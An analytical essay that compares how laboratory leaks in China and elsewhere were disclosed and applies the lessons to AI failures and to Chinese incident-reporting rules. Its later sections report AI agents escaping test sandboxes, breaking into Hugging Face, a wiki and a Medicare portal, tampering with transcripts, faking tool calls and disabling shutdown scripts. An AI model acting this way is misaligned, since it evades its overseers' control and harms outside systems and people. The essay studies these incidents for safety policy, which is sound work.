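The Pirbright site, south-west of London, housed a public animal-health institute and a vaccine plant owned by Merial. A damaged drain between them leaked foot-and-mouth virus into the ground some time between 13 and 26 July 2007, and vehicles carried contaminated mud towards nearby farms. Britain announced the outbreak on 3 August, after the disease appeared in cattle. People at the site had long known about the damaged pipes but had not repaired them.

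The English authorities were fast, but they also missed part of the outbreak at first. Inspectors overlooked an infected farm, the government lifted its restrictions on moving livestock too early, and a second group of farms had outbreaks from mid-September. A first count can therefore be too low even when nobody is hiding anything. Lanzhou differs because the higher count existed for more than six months before the city published it.

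The closest technical match for the Lanzhou leak was in Girona, where a ventilation failure at a veterinary vaccine plant infected 28 of 164 workers with a live brucellosis strain, according to Vives-Soto and colleagues. Of those 28, 22 had symptoms. Vives-Soto and colleagues cite a 1987 medical article but do not say when the public learned of the leak. Another 20 workers had chronic brucellosis, which may mean that earlier exposures were never identified as leaks.

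A routine sewage sample taken at a polio vaccine site in Bilthoven on 15 November 2022 contained live poliovirus. The site then tested its employees, found one infected and isolated that person until the virus had gone. A journal article reported the infection early in 2023, less than three months after the sample was taken, and an official announcement may have come sooner. Investigators never established how the employee caught the virus.

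Sverdlovsk was by far the worst case. Staff at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without it. At least 66 people died. Dhawan and colleagues write that the authorities told residents in June 1980 that contaminated meat was to blame, but by other accounts officials blamed meat from the start. The KGB, the Soviet security service, destroyed most of the hospital records. Russian President Boris Yeltsin reportedly acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, thirteen years after the accident, but the government has since returned to the meat explanation.

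The cause of the most recent Russian case is still disputed. A 28-year-old employee of a plague research institute near Irkutsk in Siberia reportedly broke a tube of plague bacteria on 25 September 2026 (Du, 2026, *Russian anti-plague institute employee dies of pneumonia of unknown etiology, raising concerns*). By 2 October she had died, nearly 200 people were under observation, and a regional leader had spoken publicly (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague*). The federal health agency called her illness pneumonia of unknown cause and said it had found no microbe connected with her work (Contagion Live, 2026, *Russian Lab Worker Dies in Suspected Pneumonic Plague Case*), and if it is right, there was no plague infection to disclose.

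### Who noticed first

In both Chinese cases, someone outside the responsible institution noticed the problem first, so outside detection alone cannot explain why Beijing was faster. But the two outsiders faced different risks. The Beijing hospital had no connection to the virology institute, so it risked little by reporting a patient who had tested positive for SARS. The Lanzhou institute found infections among its own mice and students, and for several weeks it had good reason to think that the leak was its own. An outsider that fears it caused a leak may be as cautious about reporting it as an insider.

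Beijing is a better test, because the same ministry handled two groups of infections from the same laboratory. A hospital discovered the April outbreak, and the public heard about it within a day. Nobody at the institute reported the February illnesses, and the ministry was slow to confirm them.

Insiders abroad who saw a leak also often did little about it. The scientist in Taiwan still took his flight. At Sverdlovsk, staff alerted senior officers, who told neither the city nor the defence ministry in Moscow. Routine monitoring partly avoids this problem. The sewage test in Bilthoven, for example, did not depend on an employee noticing an accident or admitting to one.

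### Contagion and deaths

The biggest reason disclosure was faster in Beijing than in Lanzhou is that SARS spreads between people and brucellosis almost never does. A contagious disease forces the authorities to trace contacts, which they can't do in secret. Beijing quarantined 747 people, whose relatives and employers would have wanted to know why. Lanzhou tested far more people, but each learned only their own result, so a resident who tested positive couldn't tell that 3,000 others had too.

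The foreign cases mostly fit the pattern of faster disclosure when an infection could spread. Disclosure was quick in Taiwan; at Pirbright, where the virus spread between farm animals; and in Irkutsk, where officials had to consider a form of plague that passes between people through the air. It was slow in Sverdlovsk, where the leak was of anthrax, which does not spread between people that way. The February cases in Beijing also fit, because the workers were no longer infectious when the ministry tested them.

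Sverdlovsk also shows that people may see the response to an outbreak without learning its source. The authorities hosed down buildings with chlorine solution and vaccinated about 47,000 people. Residents could hardly have missed this, but they could not tell from it where the anthrax had come from.

Deaths are a weak guide to how quickly a leak is disclosed. The death of the student's mother helped raise the alarm in Anhui, and Lanzhou, where disclosure was slower, had no reported deaths. But the Pirbright leak became public within three weeks without killing anybody, and the Sverdlovsk leak stayed secret even though it killed dozens. A death makes a leak harder to overlook, but it also makes disclosure more damaging for whoever is responsible.

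The number of victims may matter more, at least where doctors can freely share information about cases. In April 1955, the American company Cutter Laboratories sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. This was a contaminated product rather than a leak, but as in Beijing, the virus had not been adequately inactivated. The vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten, and it was off the market by 27 April. Vaccine made by another company, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the report on Wyeth was kept from both the public and the health authorities. Both cases happened in the United States in 1955, so a free press and an elected government do not guarantee disclosure.

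### Foreign attention and WHO

By 2004, SARS had reached 29 countries and killed 774 people. Other governments wanted to hear about any new case at once, and China had promised more openness after the criticism of 2003. The brucellosis outbreak in Gansu threatened nobody abroad. Foreign attention probably pushed the ministry to act fast in April 2004, but this is hard to prove because the danger to people in Beijing was also a reason to act fast.

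Attention from abroad can also make a government more secretive. The Sverdlovsk plant made anthrax for weapons, so admitting the accident would have meant admitting a breach of the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The Soviet government refused to let independent scientists investigate. China likewise publicly refused WHO's requests for laboratory records from Wuhan.

WHO learned of the Beijing outbreak from the ministry, so it cannot have caused the first announcement. It had more influence later, through a July statement, reprinted by Infection Control Today, that gave dates for the February infections when the ministry reportedly had not. No outside agency published its own account of the Lanzhou leak, so residents had to rely on the city or on journalists. WHO has urged Russia to be fully transparent about Irkutsk, but the federal agency still contradicted the regional reports.

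An earlier case suggests how much faster China's disclosure had become by 2004. In May 1977, a strain of influenza that had been extinct for about twenty years reappeared in north-east China. Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to a laboratory, though others suspect a vaccine trial. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Chinese reports reached WHO a year later, eight months after the Soviet Union's.

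### The centre, the city and the owner

The national health ministry handled disclosure in Beijing, while a province and a city handled it in Lanzhou. This contrast partly supports the view that China's central government is open and its local governments hide things, since local officials in Lanzhou had a large employer to protect and had to explain why a vaccine plant stood among blocks of flats.

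But central control was not enough to get the February 2004 infections disclosed. The central government also knew about the Lanzhou outbreak. National ministries had sent experts there in December 2019 and could have asked for the residents' test results at any time in the following nine months. In Irkutsk, the regional leader spoke more freely about plague than the federal agency did. The more open level of government may simply be the one with less to lose.

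Ownership explains less of the difference in speed. The state owned both the Beijing institute and the Lanzhou plant, but the plant's parent company was also listed on a stock exchange. Caixin (2020) reported that the news in September 2020 cut the parent company's value by $248 million. That is about twenty times the 80 million yuan the company later expected to pay in compensation, so it had a strong financial reason to want the leak kept quiet. But the city, not the company, held the residents' test results and could have published them without the company's agreement. The Soviet Union also concealed the Sverdlovsk leak, although that facility had no shareholders.

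### The press and the pandemic

In both cities, a Chinese business magazine published figures that officials were holding back. The ministry confirmed Caijing's 2004 report 41 days later, while Lanzhou responded to Caixin's 2020 report after one day. In *More than 3,200 revealed to have contracted brucellosis in Gansu* (2020), Apple Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper critical of the Chinese government, also linked the city's figures to the article in which Caixin had asked why the updates had stopped.

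The faster response in Lanzhou is not surprising, because thousands of residents had a direct interest in the article and the company's investors were selling their shares. The two workers in Beijing had recovered, and few people outside the laboratory were waiting for news of them.

Officials had acknowledged that something had gone wrong before either magazine reported the leak, so journalists knew where to look and whom to interview. The press therefore helps explain how the missing numbers came out, but not why the first statement was fast in one city and slow in the other. A report may achieve very little without a domestic press free to follow it up. A Russian émigré magazine, for example, described the Sverdlovsk accident within a year, but the Soviet government went on denying it.

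Covid-19 probably lengthened the silence in Lanzhou, but it is unlikely to have caused it. The pandemic cannot explain the delays in 2019, and in 2020 the city did other work on the leak without publishing a count. The ministry had also held back news of the February infections in 2004, when there was no pandemic.

### What two cases cannot separate

Almost every factor that might have made disclosure faster in Beijing was absent in Lanzhou. SARS was contagious, had killed someone, alarmed other countries and interested WHO, and the national ministry was in charge. With only two cases, each of these five factors fits the outcome perfectly, and any one of them could explain it alone.

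The other cases weaken two of the five explanations. Deaths did not produce disclosure at Sverdlovsk, and WHO arrived too late to account for the first announcement in Beijing. That leaves contagion, foreign attention and central control. In 2004 the ministry was fast in April but slow to disclose the February infections. It was in charge both times and foreigners cared about SARS both times, so something else must explain the difference.

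Contagion could explain the difference, since the April patients were infectious and the February workers had recovered. It could also depend on who detected the infections first, since a hospital found the April outbreak, while the institute and then the ministry held the evidence about February. Separating these explanations would require a contagious leak that an insider noticed first, or a non-contagious one that an outsider noticed first.

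Disclosure was fast in Taiwan, which roughly fits the first description, and slow in Lanzhou, which fits the second. Both cases suggest that how soon officials speak depends more on whether the disease is contagious than on who detects it first. The evidence is thin because Taiwan has a different government from mainland China, and somebody other than the scientist may have been the first to suspect SARS.

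Contagion does less to explain when the full count was disclosed, because by the time officials in either city had the missing results, publishing them would not have prevented further spread between people. In both cases, only officials could add up the test results, and the total came out after a journalist had obtained it.

### Seven leaks out of seventy

Dhawan and colleagues also looked for patterns in how leaks become public. From their list of 70 incidents, they chose seven for close study because other researchers had already published analyses of how the disease spread and how governments responded. The seven were the Cutter vaccine, the 1977 influenza, Sverdlovsk, a 1995 epidemic of a horse virus in Venezuela and Colombia, the SARS infections of 2003 and 2004, Pirbright, and Lanzhou.

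They then drew up 33 warning signs, 19 biological and 14 institutional, and found between 13 and 19 of them in each case. One of their seven recurring themes was that governments were late to act and to inform the public. They consider Pirbright something of an exception and credit the stricter rules for animal disease. Under those rules, a government must report a confirmed outbreak within 24 hours and risks immediate trade bans if it is late. The International Health Regulations carry no comparable penalty.

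Their finding is plausible, but the study's design cannot show that leaks in general become public late. Cover-ups attract investigators and historians, so a sample of well-studied leaks probably contains too many cover-ups. They also treat Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing as a single case, which hides the differences between them, and they do not measure delays in days.

Dhawan and colleagues also did not examine a matching group of natural outbreaks. Officials in Guangdong concealed SARS for weeks in early 2003, when no laboratory was involved, so late communication is weak evidence that an outbreak came from a laboratory. The researchers offer their warning signs only as a way to generate hypotheses.

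### The leaks that nobody hears about

A larger problem is that every comparison in this section can include only leaks that became public. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be.

Suppose 100 leaks happen. Outsiders notice 50 of them, and 45 of those become public. Only insiders know about the other 50, and 5 of those become public. A researcher who collects every public leak will find 50, including 45 that outsiders noticed. The researcher may conclude that outsiders notice 90% of leaks, when they actually notice half, because the collection leaves out the 50 leaks that never became public.

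The researcher also cannot tell from the known leaks how many others there are. Suppose that 200 leaks happen, outsiders again notice half, and disclosure is half as likely as before, at 45% for the leaks outsiders notice and 5% for the rest. The researcher will find the same 50 leaks, 45 of them noticed by outsiders, but this time 150 will remain hidden.

The same bias affects measured delays. A leak that never becomes public has no disclosure date, so the average leaves it out and makes institutions look faster to disclose than they are. Deadly leaks are probably over-represented too. Of the 70 incidents that Dhawan and colleagues list, 29 (about 40%) killed somebody, which seems too high a share for leaks in general.

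This also limits what we can infer about China from the foreign cases. A country with more known leaks may have worse laboratories, or it may have more doctors and journalists who are able to report them. Routine tests can help get around this problem by finding leaks that made nobody ill enough to attract attention. The sewage sample in Bilthoven revealed a leak that had infected a single worker. A country that ran such tests at every site and published all the results could begin to estimate how many leaks were missing from its accident reports.

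## The argument from laboratory leaks to AI failures, and what it predicts

Drexel and Kelley (2023) argued in the Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China and that the government would make any such accident worse. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their long list of Chinese disasters included neither the 2004 Beijing leak nor the Lanzhou leak.

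### Haste, mismanagement and censorship

Drexel and Kelley first discuss haste. China's government wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they think that a challenger usually takes more risks than the country it is trying to overtake. The public is unlikely to slow AI development. In a survey that Ipsos published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents expected more benefit than harm from AI, compared with 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley's examples of earlier haste include the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to speed up farming and industry, in which an estimated 30 million people starved. They also cite a rocket that crashed into a town in 1996 and He Jiankui, the scientist who secretly edited the genes of human embryos.

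Drexel and Kelley next argue that officials mismanage crises because they can lose their posts for reporting bad news. In the 1990s at least a million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed the evidence for years. Drexel and Kelley also cite the concealment of SARS in 2002 and 2003, and the weeks that passed before China acknowledged, on 20 January 2020, that Covid-19 spread between people.

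Finally, they argue that censorship keeps China from learning from its disasters. Toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned baby milk in 2008 and a train crash near Wenzhou in 2011 all caused an outcry. Each time the authorities found scapegoats and announced reforms that, in Drexel and Kelley's view, did little to improve safety. They call the result "disaster amnesia". In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that Chinese whistleblowers have "essentially no protections" and rarely manage to alert the public, which probably leads many to keep quiet.

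CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel wrote with Caleb Withers, puts the three premises into one sentence and concludes that AI catastrophes have an "outsized likelihood" of starting in China. They define a catastrophe partly by whether its effects are "initially unmanageable or mismanaged". Under that definition, a government that handles accidents badly will have more catastrophes even if its laboratories have no more accidents than anyone else's.

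Drexel and Kelley give stronger evidence that Chinese officials conceal disasters than that disasters are more likely to start in China. They do not compare the number of accidents in China with the number elsewhere. The Great Leap Forward was a deliberate policy, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would hide a software failure. The HIV and SARS cases are more relevant, because officials knew of a danger and kept it from the people at risk. Drexel and Kelley could also have cited Lanzhou. The April 2004 outbreak in Beijing would have fit their argument less well, because the health ministry announced it so quickly.

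Drexel and Kelley acknowledged in 2023 that China's push in AI had "not yet produced any crises". Three years later, the best-known escape from an AI lab was American. In July 2026 OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on a test of hacking skills, and some of them got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident*. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into this type of risk. If it wasn't advanced enough, China's cleaner record shows little about how careful its labs are. That explanation may not hold for long, since officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, told a foreign diplomat in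 July that one of the best Chinese models was three to six months behind its American rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026).

### Chinese attention to AI safety

Other researchers think this picture of a careless China is out of date. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces how concern about extreme AI risks spread from a few prominent scientists around 2020 to the Communist Party's leadership. In July 2024 a major party document called for a system to oversee AI safety. That call comes shortly after a passage on monitoring and early warning for biosafety, so China's leaders have themselves grouped AI with biological dangers like the leaks in Beijing and Lanzhou.

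Regulators have since become more specific. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in 2024 said future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents.

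Some people in China have also asked for more openness about failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, a co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 called for more rigorous disclosure that separates confirmed facts from speculation, according to ChinaTalk. A scholar at a state think tank proposed in Huanqiu (2026) that the makers of the most capable models publish standard safety reports and let outsiders check their tests. He wanted to prevent a "Chernobyl moment" in AI. Drexel and Kelley also open their article with Chernobyl.

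Sceptics question how much of this will affect Chinese labs. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the body China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes mainly represents China abroad. It does not appear designed to test models at home, although some of its member organisations test them. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, cautions against assuming that China worries about the same AI risks as the West. In *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, Remler (2026) goes further and calls China's AI rules "an instrument of political control".

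Remler probably underrates the scientists Sheehan describes, but both accounts can be right about disclosure. A government that fears losing control of AI has good reason to want to learn of a failure early, and rules written for political control help it do so. Neither the fear nor the rules give it much reason to tell the public. The health ministry's worry about SARS in the winter of 2003–04, for example, did not lead to prompt disclosure of the February infections in Beijing.

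### Secrecy in American companies

Another reply to Drexel and Kelley is that American companies also keep quiet about failures. Between May and June 2026, OpenAI agents reportedly took over a German programmers' wiki during test tasks and posted more than 10,000 messages, some about evading restrictions. The incident drew wide attention only around September, when China's Ministry of State Security publicised it, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). The ministry had an interest in embarrassing an American company, but there was a similar case in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age (November 2026).

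Lanzhou's residents also waited about three months between the end of the leak and the first official statement. OpenAI may not have noticed its agents' behaviour at once, so some of its delay may have been slow detection rather than silence. Some of the delay in Lanzhou was also slow detection, because nobody found the infected mice until November.

The difference is clearer once a failure is known. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. In Lanzhou, the missing count became public only after a magazine investigated. AsiaOne notes that Chinese AI companies have faced less public scrutiny than American ones and fewer warnings from their own employees. Drexel and Kelley's argument is therefore better supported for what happens after a failure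 becomes known than for the initial silence.

Uneven scrutiny also distorts comparisons of AI failures between countries, as it does for lab leaks. Reuters reporters examined more than 200 documents and found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had escaped to the wider internet, according to their article, which AsiaOne carried. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told them that such incidents "might not be publicly reported". The known cases therefore can't show which country has more failures.

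### Antibodies and log files

AI failures and laboratory leaks can both begin with a safeguard that nobody has properly tested. Staff in Beijing trusted detergents to kill the SARS virus, and OpenAI's staff trusted sandboxes (closed environments) to keep an agent off the internet. *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, in Pearls and Irritations, similarly compares a recent AI test that went wrong with the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, blaming "human error and hubris" in both cases.

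Laboratory leaks and AI failures leave very different evidence. Antibody tests in May 2004 revealed the Beijing infections from February, and tests in Lanzhou were still finding people with antibodies more than a year after the leak there. Neither the institute nor the vaccine plant could destroy this evidence, because it was in other people's blood. But an AI developer can delete its log files or not keep them.

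An agent may also interfere with the log of its actions, which a bacterium cannot do to a patient's medical file. According to ChinaTalk, METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in the July incident were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and a few found a way to fake tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts.

But an intact log is much more informative than a blood test, because it can show what an agent did and in what order. Investigators published a detailed account of the OpenAI agents' escape within two months, while the public still does not know why the Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant. Investigators should therefore be able to explain some AI failures far better than any laboratory leak, but they may find nothing about others.

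### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can monitor an AI company more easily than a vaccine plant, at least once an agent acts outside the company's own systems. The agent then has to use networks and websites that other people run, and those people keep their own logs. Hugging Face, for example, used its logs to work out what had happened. This protection has limits, because agents left thousands of messages on the German wiki, a site run by someone else, and most of the world still did not hear about them for months.

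Chinese labs also release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. If a test shows that a released model behaves dangerously, a researcher in another country can repeat the test without the company's permission, whereas nobody could repeat the Lanzhou leak. Such checks are possible only for released models, and only if somebody does the testing. Remler found few independent evaluations of Chinese systems. By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three, and they came out weeks or months late.

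The leading Chinese labs are mostly private companies that publish technical papers and want foreign users, so they have more commercial reason than the Lanzhou plant to answer a critic abroad. They have less reason to disclose a failure that no one else has seen. Sheehan found in 2024 that China's top AI companies published relatively little safety research, and that much of the country's safety research came from universities. A lab that regularly publishes papers therefore won't necessarily disclose its accidents.

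No treaty like the International Health Regulations obliges governments to warn each other about AI failures. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

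A channel also works only if officials are willing to use it. Thorbecke recalls that China declined a call on a Pentagon crisis line after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to judge models, set thresholds and act, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". For now, any Chinese notification to the United States would be voluntary, much like China's notification to WHO in April 2004, before the treaty covered SARS.

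### Four predictions

Contagion best explains how soon officials disclosed the laboratory leaks. The closest equivalent in AI is a failure that keeps doing harm until outsiders act, for instance by changing their passwords or deleting a faulty model from their computers. The company or the authorities then have to tell those people something. They don't have to if the failure is already over, as the Lanzhou leak was when the first students tested positive.

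The table gives predictions for failures at Chinese frontier AI labs. The delays run from the first detection to the first public statement by the company or a Chinese authority. For failures noticed abroad, they start from foreign publication instead. The ranges are rough judgements, because a handful of leaks can't support more precise ones. They also partly reflect hindsight, since in August 2026, for example, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had already bypassed a British testing sandbox, according to The Straits Times.

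| Who notices first | Delay | First statement | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff or monitoring software | Usually no disclosure; otherwise 3 to 12 months | A passage in a technical paper, with few dates and the problem already fixed | Rare, and prompted by a leaked document or an unrelated investigation |
| Another Chinese organisation | 1 to 6 weeks if word spreads online; otherwise months or never | A fault at that organisation, affecting few people | The AI company's name within about two months, and higher numbers after press coverage |
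| Someone abroad | Up to 2 weeks after foreign publication | The company confirms a narrow technical point, and officials say little or question the critics' motives | A fix, but no release of the original logs |
| The Chinese public, through mass harm | Up to 2 days | The disruption and what people should do, without AI's part in it | The cause in 1 to 3 months and the full count in 2 to 12 months |

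The prediction for failures seen only inside the lab is based on the two Beijing infections of February 2004, which were discovered only because a separate outbreak led to blood tests. The journal article about the unnamed Chongqing vaccine company, which took 679 days to appear, is a further guide to the timing of the first statement. AI labs should be quicker because they can publish a technical report with each new model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed in such a report that one of its models had escaped a test sandbox.

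A lack of disclosures would not confirm this prediction, because a lab that has hidden a failure looks the same from outside as a lab that has had none. If several Chinese AI labs disclosed failures that no outsider knew about, in dated accounts published within a month of the failures, the Beijing institute's conduct would be a poor guide to theirs. One such account would be weaker evidence against the prediction, because a company might publish a single harmless failure to advertise how careful it is.

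The veterinary institute in Lanzhou is the best guide to failures that another Chinese organisation notices. If an AI agent deleted records at a bank, the bank's managers might well suspect their own staff or settings first, just as the institute had reason to suspect its own laboratories. They would also worry about losing customers. A regulator might hear within days, but the public would probably not hear until employees started talking online, as the institute's students did. If the agent were still damaging other banks, the Beijing hospital that reported the nurse would be a better guide, and the first statement should come within days.

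This prediction would be wrong if AI companies regularly named themselves and gave full numbers within a week, before any rumour or press report. It could also be too optimistic. If hundreds of employees knew about a serious failure and neither the company nor the authorities said anything for six months, that would suggest information was controlled more tightly than in Lanzhou in 2019.

The forecast for failures noticed abroad has the weakest basis, because foreigners were not the first to notice any of the Chinese leaks described here. It rests on the Soviet denials over Sverdlovsk and on China's refusal to share laboratory records from Wuhan with WHO. A Chinese AI company will probably respond faster than either government did, because it has foreign users to keep. Officials have less to gain from agreeing with a foreign critic. ChinaTalk reports that on 30 August 2026 a commentary channel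 of the state broadcaster CCTV accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. Officials could easily say the same about a foreign report on a Chinese model.

This prediction would be wrong if a Chinese lab gave foreign investigators its original logs, or if Chinese authorities announced a failure before the foreign victim did. A quick software fix would not count against the prediction, because a company can repair a fault without showing anyone how it happened.

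An AI failure that harms many people in China should prompt the fastest first statement, as the contagious outbreak in Beijing did. If an AI agent shut down hospital computers or a payment system across a province, people would notice within minutes and officials would have to tell them what to do. The first notice would probably call it a system fault, because investigators would need time to establish what the agent had done and officials would have little reason to guess in public. But the ministry named a suspected source within two days in the Beijing case, so an equally early mention of AI is possible, though unlikely.

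The prediction that the full count will be slower is based on Lanzhou, where it came 363 days after the first statement, and Beijing, where it came 70 days after. Officials would have to decide who counts as harmed, and they could leave out a patient whose operation was postponed as easily as a resident with antibodies but no diagnosis. If victims can't see the harm, as in the theft of millions of medical records, disclosure should be slow from the start, as it was in Lanzhou, because each victim would know at most about their own case. A week of official silence during an obvious breakdown would be evidence against the prediction of a fast first statement, as would a full count within a month, without pressure from the press, against the prediction of a slow count.

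## What Chinese AI companies must report, and to whom

A Chinese AI company that has a serious cybersecurity incident must tell the authorities within four hours. This deadline comes from measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued on 11 September 2025 and that took effect on 1 November. The measures apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services through one, so AI labs face much the same reporting rules as other online businesses.

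### Grades, deadlines and penalties

The CAC sorts incidents into four grades: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. Companies need not report general incidents. Guidelines attached to the measures define each grade using both descriptions and numerical thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. For example, companies must report a leak of more than a million people's personal information, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

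| Who has the incident | First report goes to | Deadline | If the incident is major or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The sector's regulator and the police | 1 hour | The regulator tells the CAC within 30 minutes |
| A central government body | Its own cybersecurity office | 2 hours | The office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| Anyone else, including most AI companies | The provincial branch of the CAC | 4 hours | The branch tells the CAC within 1 hour |

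The CAC proposed a one-hour reporting limit but relaxed it to four hours, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025). A company that suspects a crime must also report it to the police, according to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025).

Companies that report late, falsely or not at all can be punished, but those that report on time may be treated leniently, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*. This gives managers a better reason to report than the laboratory regulation does, since reporting a confirmed infection under that regulation temporarily closes the laboratory.

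All these reports go to officials. The measures leave public warnings to other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which generally requires a company to tell people when their data has leaked. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules, according to CBL Translations' English version of the measures.

### An agent that escapes without doing damage

Suppose a lab in Shanghai is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent finds a fault in its sandbox, reaches the open internet and looks at a few websites. An engineer notices the traffic the next morning and shuts the agent down. Nobody outside the lab has lost anything.

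The lab runs a network, so the measures apply to it, and a software defect is one of the causes they list. But according to the CAC's explanation, published by Huanqiu, an incident must both harm a network, a system or its data and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The lab could argue that neither happened. A strict regulator might reply that a broken sandbox is a damaged system, but would struggle to show any effect on society. Even if the escape counted as an incident, it would almost certainly fall into the lowest grade, so the lab would probably not have to report it to anyone.

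*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, defines an incident more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm, so this escape would count. China's 2025 law on public health emergencies is also broader, since it requires organisations to report an emergency that may have happened. A vaccine plant with a suspected leak therefore has a clearer duty to report than an AI lab with a confirmed but harmless escape.

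If the agent had copied the records of 1.2 million customers from a Chinese retailer, the incident would be over the threshold. The retailer would have to report the leak, and the lab might have to as well. The authorities could then hear from the victim first, just as Beijing's health officials heard about SARS from a hospital. An American victim would have no duty to report to the CAC, and the lab could claim that damage abroad had no negative effect on China. The definition does not make clear whether that claim would succeed.

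### Rules and guidance written for AI

| Document | Status | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Tell the authorities promptly about illegal content or misuse |
| Deepfake provisions, 2023 | Binding | Keep records and tell the authorities about illegal or harmful content |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Binding | No new duties |
| Emergency guide for generative AI services, 2025 | Guidance | Classify incidents and prepare a response |
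| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Build safety into every stage, from design to retirement |

The two sets of binding rules from 2023 set no reporting deadline in hours, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). They mainly concern a model's output and how people use it, so they do not fit an agent that breaks out of a test on its own. The legislature added the AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it introduced no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

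The emergency guide comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks them partly by the importance of the affected service and the size of the losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It also adopts the four phases that China uses for floods and epidemics: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cautions that much technical work remains to make those phases specific to AI. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the guide refers only briefly to the risks of the most advanced models. A company could follow the guide and still have no plan for an agent that resists being shut down.

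TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals with such agents more directly. It warns that a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers or hide its abilities. One passage describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and others that broke out of isolation and into real systems. It attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name the models or their developers. Health investigators in Chongqing likewise did not name the vaccine company they described in 2022.

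Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company (interview reprinted by 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies therefore have reason to take it seriously, although a regulator could hardly punish one just for ignoring it. An earlier version had the same legal status (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

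According to a report on the new framework by the state broadcaster 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should have emergency procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems. In the same report, Tang Ning, of a cybersecurity industry alliance, suggested that industry bodies pass incident notices to client organisations and security firms. This would help other companies protect themselves, and a notice sent to hundreds of them would be hard to keep secret. But ordinary users would hear about an incident only if somebody passed the notice on.

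More rules are probably coming. TC260 has published a 90-page report on AI agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported.

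### Officials on loss of control

Senior officials now talk openly about AI escaping human control. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control of AI if governments were slow to regulate it, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

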